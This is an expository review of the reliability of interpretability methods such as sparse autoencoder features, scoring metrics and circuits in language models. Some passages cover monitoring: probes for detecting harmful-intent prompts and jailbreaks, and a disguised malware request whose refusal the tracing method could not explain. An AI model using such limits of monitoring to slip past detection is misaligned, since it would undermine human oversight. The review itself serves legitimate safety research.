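Even a complete list of the texts that activate a feature leaves out similar texts that don't activate it. If every text on the list is a harmful request, the feature could still be inactive on most harmful requests, so the list doesn't show that the feature reliably detects them. In *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) measure a feature's sensitivity, which is how reliably it activates on texts similar to those that activate it.

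For each feature, a language model saw 15 active excerpts, ten of them the strongest, and wrote ten similar texts. The feature's sensitivity is the share of the new texts that activate it. In the GPT-2 XL audit, a mismatch could come from either the neuron or its explanation. This method uses no explanation, but the new texts could be poor imitations. To check this, human raters compared some of them with the originals without knowing which texts were which. They judged 79% of the generated texts that had failed to activate a feature "indistinguishable" from its real examples, compared with 83% of texts that had activated the feature.

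Most features did well, but some with high interpretability scores had low sensitivity. Of 1,347 features with scores of at least 0.9, 82 (6%) responded to half or fewer of the new texts, and 23 (2%) responded to a fifth or fewer. A standard score would not reveal this problem in any of them.

Sensitivity also fell as SAEs grew. Average sensitivity was between 0.92 and 0.94 for SAEs with 65,000 features and between 0.85 and 0.87 for those with a million, so the average feature in the larger SAEs missed about twice as many texts. The same trend appeared in smaller SAEs of seven different designs. One possible cause is feature absorption. When an SAE has features for both "mathematics" and "algebra", the "mathematics" feature can learn to stay inactive on texts about algebra, because training favors using fewer features. Larger SAEs have more room for such specific features. The top examples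 of the "mathematics" feature would still be about mathematics, so they wouldn't reveal that it misses algebra texts.

Tian and colleagues also had to exclude features that had too few active excerpts or often became inactive when the excerpts were shortened. This removed 51% of the features from the SAEs with 65,000 features and 79% from those with a million. If the excluded features are less sensitive than the rest, both averages are too high, and the average for the larger SAEs is probably further off, so the true decline would be steeper. If they are more sensitive, the decline could be smaller or absent. Among the features kept in one large SAE, the rare ones were about as sensitive as the common ones, which suggests that rarity alone makes little difference. These data can't show whether features that need a long context are less sensitive.

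### What a high score does not establish

An explanation can predict a feature well even if the model never learned anything that corresponds to it. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) demonstrated this in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, using Pythia, a family of language models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. They trained SAEs on the original models and on copies whose parameters they had replaced with random numbers, which left the copies unable to produce a sensible sentence. They then explained 100 features from each SAE and scored the explanations by fuzzing. Explanations for the random copies often scored about as well as those for the originals. The scores overlapped for the largest model, but the random copies scored lower for the smallest ones.

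A likely reason is that a random network still treats the same word consistently. If "bread" always produces a similar pattern of activations, an SAE can find a feature for it, and "the word 'bread'" is an explanation that is easy to write and scores well. In a control experiment, Heap and colleagues gave each word a new random pattern every time it occurred, and the scores fell to near chance. They also found that most features in the random copies responded to only one or a few different tokens, whatever the layer. In the trained models, features in later layers responded to a greater variety of tokens, as one would expect of more abstract concepts.

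So a high average score doesn't show that an SAE has found anything the model learned. Heap and colleagues claim only that these scores cannot establish this, not that SAEs fail to find such things in trained models. The scores do distinguish a trained SAE from a random one. When Paulo and colleagues gave the SAE random parameters and left the language model intact, the median fuzzing score was 0.55, compared with 0.76 for a trained SAE.

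Scores also depend on which texts researchers use, as the apparent meaning of the BERT neuron did. Van der Ben and colleagues estimated how much each choice in the pipeline contributed to the variation in scores. For simulation on the small model Pythia-160M, the random draw of example texts accounted for 59% of the variation and the design of the SAE for less than 7%. For detection on the larger Apertus-8B, the choice of text collection accounted for 50% and the design of the SAE for 11%. One paper may therefore report a higher score for its SAE than another because the two teams used different texts.

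Averages hide much of this instability. Across four text collections, the mean detection score on Pythia-160M stayed between 0.655 and 0.688, while individual features' scores changed considerably. Some change is expected, because a feature for computer code will look different on Wikipedia than on a collection of programs. But scores also changed between two general collections of web text, where specialisation is a less convincing explanation.

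Fuzzing was the least reliable of the four scores in the study, and even rewording an explanation could change a feature's result. The comparison with random models relied mainly on fuzzing, but it used averages, which are more stable than single-feature scores, and detection gave similar results. Van der Ben and colleagues used one scoring model, one layer of each language model and at most 267 features per condition, so their percentages may not apply elsewhere.

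### Do weak activations matter?

Some researchers reply that weak activations are less important than these tests imply. An SAE reconstructs a model's activations by adding up its active features, each multiplied by its activation. A feature therefore contributes ten times as much to the sum at an activation of 20 as at an activation of 2. If strong activations have most of the effect on the output, an explanation that fits them accounts for most of the feature's effect.

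The weakness of this argument is that weak activations are usually far more numerous than strong ones. Suppose the "cooking instructions" feature has an activation of 20 on each of its ten strongest sentences and 2 on each of the other 390. The ten strongest then supply 200 of the total activation of 980, or about a fifth. If the effect on the output grows with the square of the activation, they supply 4,000 of 5,560, or 72% of the total effect. The top ten's share therefore depends on how the effect grows with activation, which may differ between features.

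Noise may well account for part of the problem. In its 2024 experiments, EleutherAI observed that weak activations tend to have less to do with the "true" feature, especially in smaller SAEs, and are harder to score. Paulo and colleagues found that explanations written from the whole range of activations became less accurate as activations weakened. But these explanations still did better on weak activations than explanations written from only the strongest ones. That wouldn't happen if weak activations were nothing but noise, so at least some of them follow a pattern that an explanation can describe.

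Strong activations also may not affect the output in the way an explanation suggests. Huang and colleagues tested this with prompts such as "The year after 2023 is". They took a neuron that supposedly represented years and replaced its activation with its value from a prompt about a different year. If the neuron carried that information, the model's answer should have changed accordingly. They found no evidence that the neurons played this role, although all of them came from the group with the best explanations.

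Some SAE features are easier to understand from their effects on the model's output than from the texts that activate them. Paulo and colleagues found one that makes the model produce words related to reputation but has no simple description in terms of its inputs. Even a perfect account of this feature's strongest examples would leave out its effect on the output. The researchers also found that, among the features whose effects they tested, those with lower fuzzing scores tended to have slightly more explainable effects.

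How much weak activations matter also depends on what the explanation is for. A researcher who only wants to know which concepts are prominent in a model's processing could ignore activations below half of a feature's maximum and claim that the label holds above that level. This is reasonable if the test uses the same threshold and the published label states it. A compromise is to sample examples with a probability that increases with their activation, so that the sample favors strong examples but still includes weaker ones.

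A threshold is less suitable for explaining how a model works, because later layers still receive the weak activations. A circuit diagram that included the "cooking instructions" feature would be misleading for laboratory protocols. Someone who switched the feature off to stop a model from giving recipes might also make it worse at chemistry. To find out how much a feature's weak activations matter, researchers could switch it off only where it is weakly active, then only where it is strongly active, and compare the changes in the model's output.

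## Are the features that researchers explain typical of the rest?

An SAE has thousands or millions of features, together called its dictionary, and researchers can examine only some of them closely. They may draw a random sample, pick the features that most influence the model, or display the ones that are easiest to understand. Each choice can give a wrong impression of the whole dictionary. Even a random sample can mislead, because some features are active hundreds of times as often as others.

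### Two ways to average interpretability

Suppose that an SAE has 1,000 features, ten of which are hard to interpret and active very often.

| | Rare features | Frequent features |
|---|---|---|
| Number of features | 990 | 10 |
| Share of tokens on which each is active | 0.1% | 40% |
| Interpretability score | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Number active on an average token | 0.99 | 4 |

The simple average of the scores is (990 × 0.8 + 10 × 0.2) / 1,000, or 0.79. But about five features are active on an average token, and about four of them are hard to interpret. Weighting each score by how often the feature is active gives (0.99 × 0.8 + 4 × 0.2) / 4.99, or 0.32. A researcher who drew 20 of the 1,000 features at random would miss all ten of the frequent, hard-to-interpret ones about 82% of the time.

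In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind recommended reporting the weighted average as well as the simple one. They imagined an extreme case in which most of an SAE's features each respond to one particular pair of words, while a small group reconstructs everything else in the activations. This SAE would have an excellent simple average and a poor weighted one. In the real SAEs they tested, features that fired more often were also less interpretable.

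The choice of average affected their comparison of SAE designs. Training usually penalises the average number of active features per token, so one feature that is active on half of all tokens adds as much to the penalty as 500 features that are each active on 0.1%. The DeepMind team added a penalty that rises with the square of a feature's frequency, which removed most of the very frequent features. By the simple average, the new design looked no better than others and perhaps slightly worse. By the weighted average, it tended to beat the standard version. The team doubted that it was an improvement, because training might just have split each frequent feature into several rarer ones that were equally hard to interpret. But splitting alone would leave the weighted average unchanged, so some features probably did become easier to explain.

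Which average is better depends on the question. The simple average reflects how many features have a clear meaning, which matters to someone searching a dictionary for a particular concept. The weighted average is better for understanding what the model does with ordinary text, but it gives almost no weight to a feature that is active only on requests for help with a bomb, since such requests are rare there.

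### Are frequently active features noise?

Some frequent features seem to be more than a by-product of training, so researchers could lose something by ignoring them. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) describes the most frequent features in several SAEs for GPT-2 small. The top two were the same in every SAE. One became more active towards the end of a text and the other towards the beginning, and they were active on about 40% and 35% of tokens, respectively. Other frequent features formed pairs that pointed in nearly opposite directions, and the less frequent member of each pair always looked uninterpretable. The paper suggests that these pairs are a symptom of faulty training.

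In *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025) tested whether SAE training itself causes these frequent features. They identified the features active on more than 10% of tokens in an SAE for Gemma 2 2B, erased those features' directions from the model's activations, and trained a new SAE on what remained. If training produced frequent features regardless of the data, the new SAE should have had them too, but it had almost none. When the researchers instead erased the directions of an equal number of less frequent features, the new SAE did learn frequent features. The frequent features must therefore come from something in the model's activations.

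Sun and colleagues also offer a better explanation for the opposite pairs. A feature's activation cannot be negative, so an SAE needs two features to represent a quantity that varies in both directions. Most features that were active on more than 30% of tokens belonged to such a pair.

Several kinds of frequent feature have recognisable roles. Some track the model's position in a sentence, a paragraph or the whole text, which is always relevant. Others make the model more likely to predict words that begin with a certain letter, or distinguish nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs from words like "the" and "in". A few affect the model's confidence in its next-word prediction.

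The meaning of some frequent features seems to change from one text to the next. One pair of features separated facts about a casino from a search for a buyer in one text, and healthcare from a press conference in another. Sun and colleagues artificially activated one member of a pair at a time while the model continued a text, then used a second language model to judge which member's examples the continuation resembled. For the 11 pairs that responded best, the judgment was uncertain in at most 5% of cases when the examples came from the same text, but in 53% to 80% when they came from other texts. An automated explanation is based on examples from many texts, so for such a feature it would probably identify no common theme and get a low score.

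Sun and colleagues could explain fewer than half of the frequent features, and they suspect some of the rest are noisy mixtures of rarer ones. Most of their analysis covers a single model. Their results show that a low interpretability score is a poor reason to dismiss a feature as noise, but they don't show how many of the frequent features are useful to the model.

### The part that no feature captures

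An SAE's features together do not reproduce an activation exactly. The difference between the activation and the SAE's reconstruction is the reconstruction error, and a study that examined every feature would still leave it out.

Researchers usually report the size of the error as the share of the variance in the activations that the SAE fails to reproduce. For SAEs trained on Pythia-70M, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, put it at 1% to 15%. But a small share can conceal a large error, as Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, demonstrate. In the middle layers of the models they studied, a few extremely large activations caused between 70% and 99.9% of the variance to lie along a single direction. SAEs reproduce this direction almost perfectly. If w is its share of the variance, then:

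unexplained share of all variance ≈ (1 − w) × unexplained share of the rest

For the language model Qwen-2.5-7B, 1 − w is about 0.0011. The SAEs left 33% of the rest unexplained, but that is only about 0.04% of the total variance (0.0011 × 33%), so the usual measure showed 99.96% explained. As with the simple average of interpretability scores, the easy part dominates the total and hides the result for the hard part.

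The error also has structure. Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, used a linear formula to predict the error from the original activation, which would be impossible if the error were random noise. The formula accounted for 70% to 95% of the variation in the size of the error and, depending on the SAE, 15% to 72% of the variation in the error itself. Larger and smaller SAEs mostly had large errors on the same tokens. In the middle layers, the part of the error that the formula could not predict stayed about the same size as SAEs grew, if the number of active features per token did not change. Engels and colleagues suspect that this part does not consist of undiscovered features, in which case building larger SAEs would not remove it.

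Researchers test whether the error affects the model's output by replacing an activation with its reconstruction and measuring how much worse the model predicts the next token. Engels and colleagues found that the predictable and unpredictable parts of the error both worsened predictions roughly in proportion to their size. Marks and colleagues had an SAE for one layer of Pythia-70M that explained 96% of the variance, but using its reconstruction raised the model's prediction loss by 0.58. The geometric mean of the probability given to the correct next token therefore fell to about 56% of its previous value. The same SAE scored 95% on a common measure of how well a reconstruction preserves the model's predictions. That measure is lenient because it compares the increase in loss with the increase from setting all the layer's activations to zero, which ruins the predictions. Newer SAEs for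 larger models may raise the loss less.

The error may be larger on unusual inputs. In *At the Edge of Understanding*, Suresh, Stanley and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model on children's stories without typos, then gave it stories with typos. When every word contained a typo, nearly 30% more features were active in one layer. A measure that combines reconstruction error with the activity of unusual features also rose with the number of typos. The study also tested jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to trick a model into answering requests it should refuse. In Llama 3.1 8B, more features were active on successful jailbreaks than on unsuccessful ones, but this does not establish that SAEs miss more of the activation during a jailbreak.

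### Coffee and coffins

In 2024, the AI company Anthropic published features from its model Claude 3 Sonnet, including a well-known one for the Golden Gate Bridge. In *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026) examined whether features generally behave as well as such examples suggest. They had no access to Claude's internals, so they used public SAEs for Llama 3.1 8B. These SAEs have about 32,000 features in each of 32 layers, and a language model wrote the feature labels.

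They first confirmed that good features exist. A coffee feature in layer 18 was active on passages about coffee in English, German and Japanese. When they strengthened it, the model completed "My favorite drink is" with coffee instead of a margarita. But a feature in layer 29 labeled "references to coffee" responded to the token "coff", including in "coffin". When they suppressed it in a sentence about a funeral, the model wrote about a casket. Similarly, a feature supposedly about Morocco responded to "morsel" and "morals".

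Ronge and colleagues also compared five coffee features from layer 18, whose labels mentioned topics such as café culture and wine. They wrote a list of ten words or phrases to fit each label and checked which feature responded most to each list. The intended feature responded most for only two of the five lists. Elsewhere they found features with narrow labels that were active on almost every token, such as one for "climate change and its impacts" that was active on 96.67% of them. A frequency-weighted average would weight such a feature heavily.

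The study does not show how common these failures are, because Ronge and colleagues picked their examples by hand, and a selection of bad features is no more representative than a selection of good ones. They acknowledge this, but argue that even a few easily found failures should worry anyone who wants to use SAEs where safety is at stake. This is a good reason to test a label before trusting it.

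It is also unclear how far the results apply to Anthropic's features. Its largest SAE had about 34 million features for one layer, and larger SAEs often divide a broad feature into more specific ones. Some of the failures may be due to inaccurate labels. For example, "the letters 'coff'" would have accurately described the feature in layer 29. Even with that label, the feature would represent a string of letters, and researchers were looking for a concept.

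### Random and chosen features

One can measure how much a selection of features overstates an SAE's interpretability by rating chosen and random features side by side. Marks and colleagues did this for Pythia-70M, asking people to rate the interpretability of each feature or neuron from 0 to 100. The chosen ones were the 30 with the largest estimated effect on each of two tasks. In the first, the model chose between singular and plural verbs. In the second, a classifier built on the model distinguished biographies of professors from those of nurses.

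| | Random | Chosen for verb task | Chosen for biography task |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAE features | 52.8 | 62.3 | 81.5 |
| Neurons | 32.6 | 30.2 | 36.0 |

Someone who saw only the features from the biography task would overestimate the average feature's score by 29 points. The task itself may be part of the reason, since many of those features simply detected gendered names and pronouns, which are easy to recognise. The chosen neurons scored about the same as the random ones, so influence alone does not seem to make a unit easier to understand. The random features still scored 20 points higher than the random neurons, which is better evidence for SAEs than a display of selected features.

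Marks and colleagues recruited the raters, who were machine learning researchers interested in AI safety, from a Slack channel. Other people might have given different ratings. Marks and colleagues do not say whether the raters knew which group a feature belonged to. If the raters knew, they may have expected the chosen features to make more sense.

Choosing features by their influence can also select ones that depend on the random starting point of training. Delisle and Tan trained several SAEs on the same data from different random starting points and checked which features recurred. They ranked features by how much the model's predictions worsened when they removed each one. In the five worst-affected models, an average of 43.5 to 48 of the 50 top-ranked features had no close match in another run, compared with 19 to 27 of 50 random features. This happened because each SAE built the single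 dominant direction from a different set of features, whose other effects cancelled out. Removing one of these features disrupted the cancellation and made predictions much worse, so the feature looked important.

In two Gemma models, where one direction was less dominant, the most important features were more likely to recur than the rest. In the affected models, removing the dominant direction before training also raised the share of important features that recurred, to between 73% and 99.5%. The problem hardly appeared in SAEs trained with a penalty on the total size of their activations. Marks and colleagues used SAEs of this type, so the problem probably does not explain their ratings.

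### Can SAE features detect harmful intent?

The DeepMind team tested whether SAEs were good enough for the practical task of detecting prompts in which a user asks for something harmful. They trained probes on layer 20 of a chat version of Gemma 2 9B, then tested them on similar prompts and on a second set with new sources and new jailbreaks. The second set also contained harmless prompts that looked harmful, such as requests for synonyms of words in a dangerous question.

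An ordinary probe, trained directly on the activations, had an AUROC of at least 0.999 on both sets. A probe that used only the best SAE feature did much worse and could not fit even the training data. Probes with about 20 features did well on familiar prompts but noticeably worse on unfamiliar ones. Smith and colleagues had expected the opposite, because they thought a few meaningful features would be less likely to pick up accidental patterns in the training data. Training the SAEs further on chat data closed only about half of the gap.

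To find out whether the reconstruction error was responsible, the team trained another probe on the complete reconstructions. On familiar prompts, it scored only 0.0018 below the ordinary probe. On unfamiliar prompts, the gap was 0.048, about 27 times as large. The SAE therefore loses information that helps a probe recognise harmful intent in new forms, and a test on familiar prompts would barely have revealed this loss.

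However, the missing part cannot explain the whole result. On the training data, the probe on complete reconstructions did almost as well as the ordinary one, so the reconstructions contained the information, but no single feature contained enough of it. Smith and colleagues suggest that harmful intent may not be a simple combination of a few concepts, that the SAE may have learned the relevant concepts badly, or that its features may represent accidental patterns just as well as real ones. *Decoder-Preserving Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) also shows that two reconstructions with equal error can preserve different information, so we cannot infer what information was lost from the size of the error alone.

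A commenter on the DeepMind post argued that the test was unfair to SAEs because the model's own concept might differ slightly from the one in the human labels, and an ordinary probe can fit those labels directly. The commenter suggested testing whether SAE features predict what the model will do, such as whether it will refuse a request. That would better test whether SAEs reveal the model's own concepts, but someone who wants to catch harmful requests still needs a detector that matches the human definition.

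The experiment, together with negative results from other groups, led the DeepMind team to give basic SAE research a lower priority. They kept SAEs as a tool, partly because one feature had exposed a flaw in their data. The feature, which seemed to respond to question marks, separated harmful from harmless prompts very well because only the harmless set contained questions. The team could confirm this by reading the prompts, so the feature was useful for finding the flaw whether or not the rest of the dictionary was as easy to interpret.

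## How much of a model's behaviour do published circuits explain?

Even a well-labelled feature shows only what a model represents, not how the model uses it to produce an answer. To learn how, researchers look for the circuit behind a behaviour. A published circuit usually reproduces the behaviour well on the kind of prompt used to find it, but often does worse on other prompts. For many behaviours, nobody has found a circuit.

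### A circuit for choosing the right name

The best-studied circuit in a language model completes sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) traced it in GPT-2 small in *Interpretability in the Wild*. They generated prompts by filling 15 sentence templates with random names, places and objects. For each prompt they measured the logit difference, which is the logarithm of the ratio between the correct name's probability and the other name's. It averaged 3.56, a ratio of about 35, and the correct name was the more probable of the two on 99.3% of prompts.

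This circuit consists of attention heads, which move information from earlier words to later ones. To test whether a head mattered, the researchers replaced its output with its output for a similar sentence about three unrelated people. If the logit difference changed sharply, they added the head to the circuit. They began with heads that affect the output directly and worked backwards to the heads that influence those. The final circuit has 26 of GPT-2 small's 144 heads. Some detect that "John" occurs twice, others direct attention away from "John", and a third group copies the remaining name to the output.

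They then tested the circuit alone by replacing the output of every head outside it with that head's average over sentences about three unrelated people. The logit difference fell from 3.56 to 3.10. The circuit therefore reproduced 87% of the model's performance, a share known as its faithfulness.

This figure applies to one narrow kind of sentence that is convenient to study. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) uses the same task partly because the answer is a single token, which makes success easy to score, and because the templates vary in controlled ways. Few of the tasks people give language models have these properties. Wang and colleagues kept the prompts that GPT-2 got wrong, but they had chosen a task on which it makes so few errors that these prompts hardly affect the average.

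The test also left much of the model running, including the block of neurons that each layer contains alongside its attention heads. When the researchers switched off all these blocks except the one in the first layer, the model could no longer do the task. Averaging over similar sentences also preserves whatever those sentences have in common, such as the need for a name at the end. The circuit therefore explains why GPT-2 gives "Mary" a higher probability than "John", but not why it predicts a name at all.

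A circuit can have high faithfulness and still leave out heads that do the job. When Wang and colleagues switched off the main heads that copy the name, the logit difference fell by only 5%, because other heads took over. So they added a stricter test, which removes the same heads from the circuit and the full model and checks whether the two still perform alike. The circuit passed when they removed heads at random or by type. But when they searched for the most damaging combinations, the gap between the circuit and the model reached 3.09, almost as large as the full model's logit difference. A smaller circuit without the backup heads had matched the full model's performance about as well as the published one, but random removals easily showed that it was incomplete.

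### Faithfulness depends on the test

Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) found in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* that a circuit's score depends greatly on which of several reasonable ways researchers use to switch off the rest of the model. The name circuit scored higher when they cut individual connections between components instead of replacing whole components, and lower when they used activations from a single other sentence instead of an average. Some combinations of these choices gave scores above 100% or below zero. If Wang and colleagues had used one of those combinations, they would have been much less confident in their circuit and might have published a different one.

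A tiny network built from a known program shows why no single method of testing whether a connection matters is correct. The network calculates the proportion of characters so far that are "x", and one of its connections carries only each character's position. Positions are the same in every input, so the connection seems unnecessary when its activation is replaced with one from another input, but it seems essential when the activation is set to zero, because that destroys the position information. An earlier study defined the correct circuit by setting activations to zero but searched for it with methods based on replacement, so the search methods appeared to fail. When Miller and colleagues used replacement for both, all three search methods recovered the circuit perfectly.

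Faithfulness also varies between prompts. The middle half of the scores for the name circuit spanned up to 50 percentage points, and a few prompts scored in the tens of thousands of percent. Miller and colleagues concluded that the circuit is faithful on average but not on many individual prompts.

Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, consider this variation largely harmless. They found that the worst scores tend to occur on prompts where the model hardly prefers either answer, because the calculation then divides by a small number. Suppose the model's logit difference is 4 on one prompt and 0.1 on another, and the circuit's is 3 and 1. The circuit scores 75% on the first prompt and 1,000% on the second, an average of 538%, although its logit differences total 4, close to the model's 4.1. Small divisors explain the extreme scores, but probably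 not all of the ordinary spread. The prompts where a model hardly prefers either answer are also the ones that someone trying to predict its mistakes would most want to understand.

### Averages that hide opposite effects

An intervention can look effective on average even if it has the opposite of the intended effect on some prompts. *An Interpretability Illusion from Population Statistics in Causal Analysis* describes a steering vector, a set of numbers that researchers add to a model's activations to push its answers in a chosen direction. On a set of questions about gun rights, the average effect increased smoothly as the steering became stronger, but on a significant fraction of the questions the steering pushed the model the wrong way. If, say, steering raised the probability of the intended answer by ten points on 70 questions and lowered it by ten points on 30, the average would still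 rise by four points.

The same post describes an SAE feature that was involved in choosing the right name only when the sentence mentioned the giver first, as in "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to". The feature had seemed important to the task, but an average over both name orders concealed this dependence on order. The post's author still expected the circuit that included the feature to hold up.

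The post recommends reporting the variance alongside the average. It warns that removing unusual prompts until the remaining ones agree easily turns into choosing data to fit the hypothesis. Removing them would also discard the evidence that the intervention sometimes backfires. Plotting the effect on every prompt, or at least reporting the share of prompts where it has the wrong sign, would keep that evidence.

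### Other sentences, other circuits

The name circuit appears to list the names, discard any that occurs twice, and output the one left. Wang and colleagues used this account to write prompts that GPT-2 should get wrong. Before the sentence about the gift, they added one such as "Mary had a good day", so that both names occurred twice. GPT-2 then ranked the wrong name above the right one on 23.4% of prompts, up from 0.7%. When the added sentence mentioned John instead, the error rate was 0.4%, so the extra length did not cause the errors.

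The procedure correctly predicted that GPT-2 would have trouble with these prompts, but it can't explain why the model still got most of them right. Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024) found in *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability* that the circuit alone did better than the full model on similar prompts.

| Prompt | Full model's logit difference | Circuit's logit difference | Faithfulness |
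|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.48 | 3.12 | 90% |
| "Mary" occurs twice | 2.12 | 2.72 | 129% |
| "Mary" occurs three times | 1.23 | 3.17 | 259% |

The circuit succeeds because of the sentences originally used to test it. Only the giver's name occurs twice in those sentences, so the circuit includes only the route by which the second "John" reaches the heads that detect repetition. The full model also detects that "Mary" is repeated, which makes it less certain. The isolated circuit never receives that information, so it always suppresses "John". A study that measured only how often the circuit gave the right answer would have missed this difference from the full model, because the circuit was nearly always right.

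But when Nainani and colleagues searched for new circuits on the longer prompts, they found all the original heads again, with some additional connections. The list of heads therefore generalised better than the explanation of what they do.

Results on other tasks are less encouraging. Wu and colleagues traced a circuit for each of 1,000 prompts on which GPT-2 small had to choose between singular and plural verbs. The prompt templates fell into two groups, and circuits overlapped substantially within each group but hardly at all between them. The researchers also saw different circuits for different templates on the name task, on a task about years, and in a second model. They doubt that anyone can find a complete circuit for a task, because people can phrase a request in countless ways. Training models to use fewer connections did not solve the problem.

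When a circuit changes with the wording, the cause may lie partly in the model and not only in a failure of the method. *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization* (2025) treats how consistently a model uses one circuit across subtasks as something that varies, and connects it with how well the model generalises.

### Simplified models on unfamiliar inputs

A circuit is a simplified version of a model, and other simplifications have the same weakness. Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, trained small language models to close brackets in sequences like "([]{})". They then took the vectors that determine which tokens an attention head attends to and reduced them to a few dimensions, as researchers often do to visualise them. With only four dimensions, the simplified model made almost the same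 predictions as the original on familiar arrangements of brackets. On new arrangements, the original was still nearly perfect, but the simplified model often made different predictions. Someone who had studied only the simplified model would have expected the original to generalise badly.

A different simplification, in which the head attended only to the single position it weighted most heavily, would instead have made the original model look more reliable than it was. The simplified model behaved like the original except on brackets nested more deeply than in training, where it did slightly better.

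The researchers repeated the experiment with models trained to predict the next character in Java code. Simplified versions matched the originals better on Java than on JavaScript, PHP and Go. The gap was largest for characters in words that had already appeared in the code. Simplifying one head that seemed to copy such words reduced agreement with the original model to 75% on Java and to as low as 61% on the other languages. There was no noticeable gap on more deeply nested Java code, perhaps because real code contains other clues to the correct bracket.

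Friedman and colleagues studied small models and simplified only one part at a time. They suggest that including unusual inputs when fitting the simplification might reduce the gap. However, a feature that matters only in rare cases may contribute so little to the overall variation that the simplification still drops it.

### How stable are circuits?

A circuit might also depend on which prompts are in the dataset. In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025) tested this with automated methods, which score every connection in a model and keep the highest-scoring ones. They resampled each dataset 100 times and searched for a circuit each time. They measured the overlap between two circuits as the number of connections they share, divided by the number that occur in either. The overlap averaged 0.56 across three tasks and three models, so two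 circuits of 100 connections each would share about 72. The circuits were less stable in two one-billion-parameter versions of Llama than in GPT-2 small.

Changing the search settings could alter the resulting circuit more than changing the data. On a task where a Llama model had to name a year later than the one in the prompt, two configurations produced circuits with an overlap of 0.086. Both circuits disagreed with the model on about 20% of inputs, so accuracy was no basis for choosing between them.

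Cutting off the list of connections at a threshold causes part of the instability. If two connections have nearly the same score, changing a few prompts can change which one is included. But the scores also vary. Even when Méloux and colleagues measured each connection's effect exactly, its standard deviation across prompts was often about half its mean. Faster, approximate methods increased the relative variation. Wu and colleagues developed a scoring method whose circuits were at least as stable as those from a leading existing method, and often more stable, so better methods can remove some of the noise.

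Méloux and colleagues also found an overlap of 0.80 between circuits from paraphrased prompts, which seems to contradict the finding that different templates use different circuits. The results probably differ because Méloux and colleagues averaged scores over a whole dataset before choosing the connections, whereas Wu and colleagues traced each prompt separately. An average over several templates can be stable even if it doesn't accurately describe any of them. Méloux and colleagues also did not paraphrase the verb task, where Wu and colleagues found two nearly separate groups.

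Unstable circuits may still be useful. *CircuitSteer* (2026) built steering vectors from circuits in Gemma 2 2B, then repeated the process with a second random draw of examples. The circuits' connections overlapped by only 0.58 to 0.77 between draws, but the steering vectors were nearly identical and changed the model's behaviour by similar amounts. Each vector is an average over the features in the circuit, so exchanging a few connections hardly affects it. With only two draws, this is limited evidence for using circuits to adjust a model, and it doesn't support reading every connection in a diagram as part of the mechanism.

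### Attribution graphs

In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) present a method for tracing how a model arrives at its next token on a single prompt. They first train a transcoder to imitate the model's blocks of neurons using more interpretable features. They then draw an attribution graph, which shows how the words of the prompt activate features, how these activate other features, and how they all contribute to the output.

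The transcoder's imitation is imperfect, like an SAE's reconstruction. To make the graph's numbers match the model's, the researchers add error nodes, which supply whatever the features fail to reproduce on that prompt. An error node contributes to other nodes but has no inputs and no interpretation, so a path traced back to one ends there.

Without this correction, a small 18-layer model in which the transcoder replaced the neurons chose the same next token as the original on 50% of test prompts. The researchers used only prompts that the original completed correctly but with less than 80% confidence. The confidence limit makes the test harder by removing obvious continuations. Because the test excludes the original's mistakes, the 50% figure does not measure how well the features reproduce them.

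A full graph can have millions of connections, so the researchers keep only the most influential nodes and connections. This typically removes nine-tenths of the nodes and reduces the explained behaviour by about 20%. For one prompt about an acronym, cutting the graph from 236 nodes to 27 lowered its completeness score from 0.87 to 0.58. The score measures how much of the input to the important nodes comes from features still in the graph. The researchers then group related features by hand and decide whether the graph makes sense.

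Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) used attribution graphs to study Claude 3.5 Haiku. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, they report that the method gave them "satisfying insight" for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, though they say this share is hard to quantify and call their published examples a biased sample. Even in the successful cases, they write, their findings capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. The share of the model's behaviour that they explained is therefore much smaller than a quarter.

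The figure would be more informative if the prompts had been a random sample of a known kind of use, and if other people had judged the graphs by a fixed standard. As a precaution, the researchers tried to run their confirming experiments only after choosing which cases to present, so that they would not leave out cases whose experiments failed. But in those experiments they usually tried an intervention at several layers and used the one with the largest effect, which makes the results look stronger.

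The failures follow patterns. One prompt used odd spelling and capital letters to disguise a request for malware that searches for passwords. Claude refused, but almost all the nodes on the disguised words were error nodes, so the graph could not show how Claude recognised the request. Ameisen and colleagues find this unsurprising because the transcoder was trained on more ordinary text. Multiple-choice questions fail for another reason. The method takes as given where each attention head attends, so the graph shows that Claude picked option B because B was marked as correct, but not how Claude identified 1945 as the year the Second World War ended.

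A failure to find a mechanism can also be hard to interpret. Lindsey and colleagues found that in about half of the rhyming poems they examined, features for possible rhyme words were active before Claude began the line, which suggests that it was planning the ending. In the other poems, Claude may not have planned, or the transcoder may have lacked a feature for the planned word. Claude could therefore have planned in anywhere from about half of the poems to all of them.

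### Do the exceptions matter most?

Critics argue that circuits leave out the most important cases. In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025) point out that an advanced model's weights take up terabytes, while an explanation has to be short enough for a person to grasp. They argue that much of a model's complexity exists to handle situations where no simple rule works. "Compression means losing edge cases", they write, and these are often where the risks are. They recommend studying broad patterns of activity across many neurons and giving mechanistic work fewer resources.

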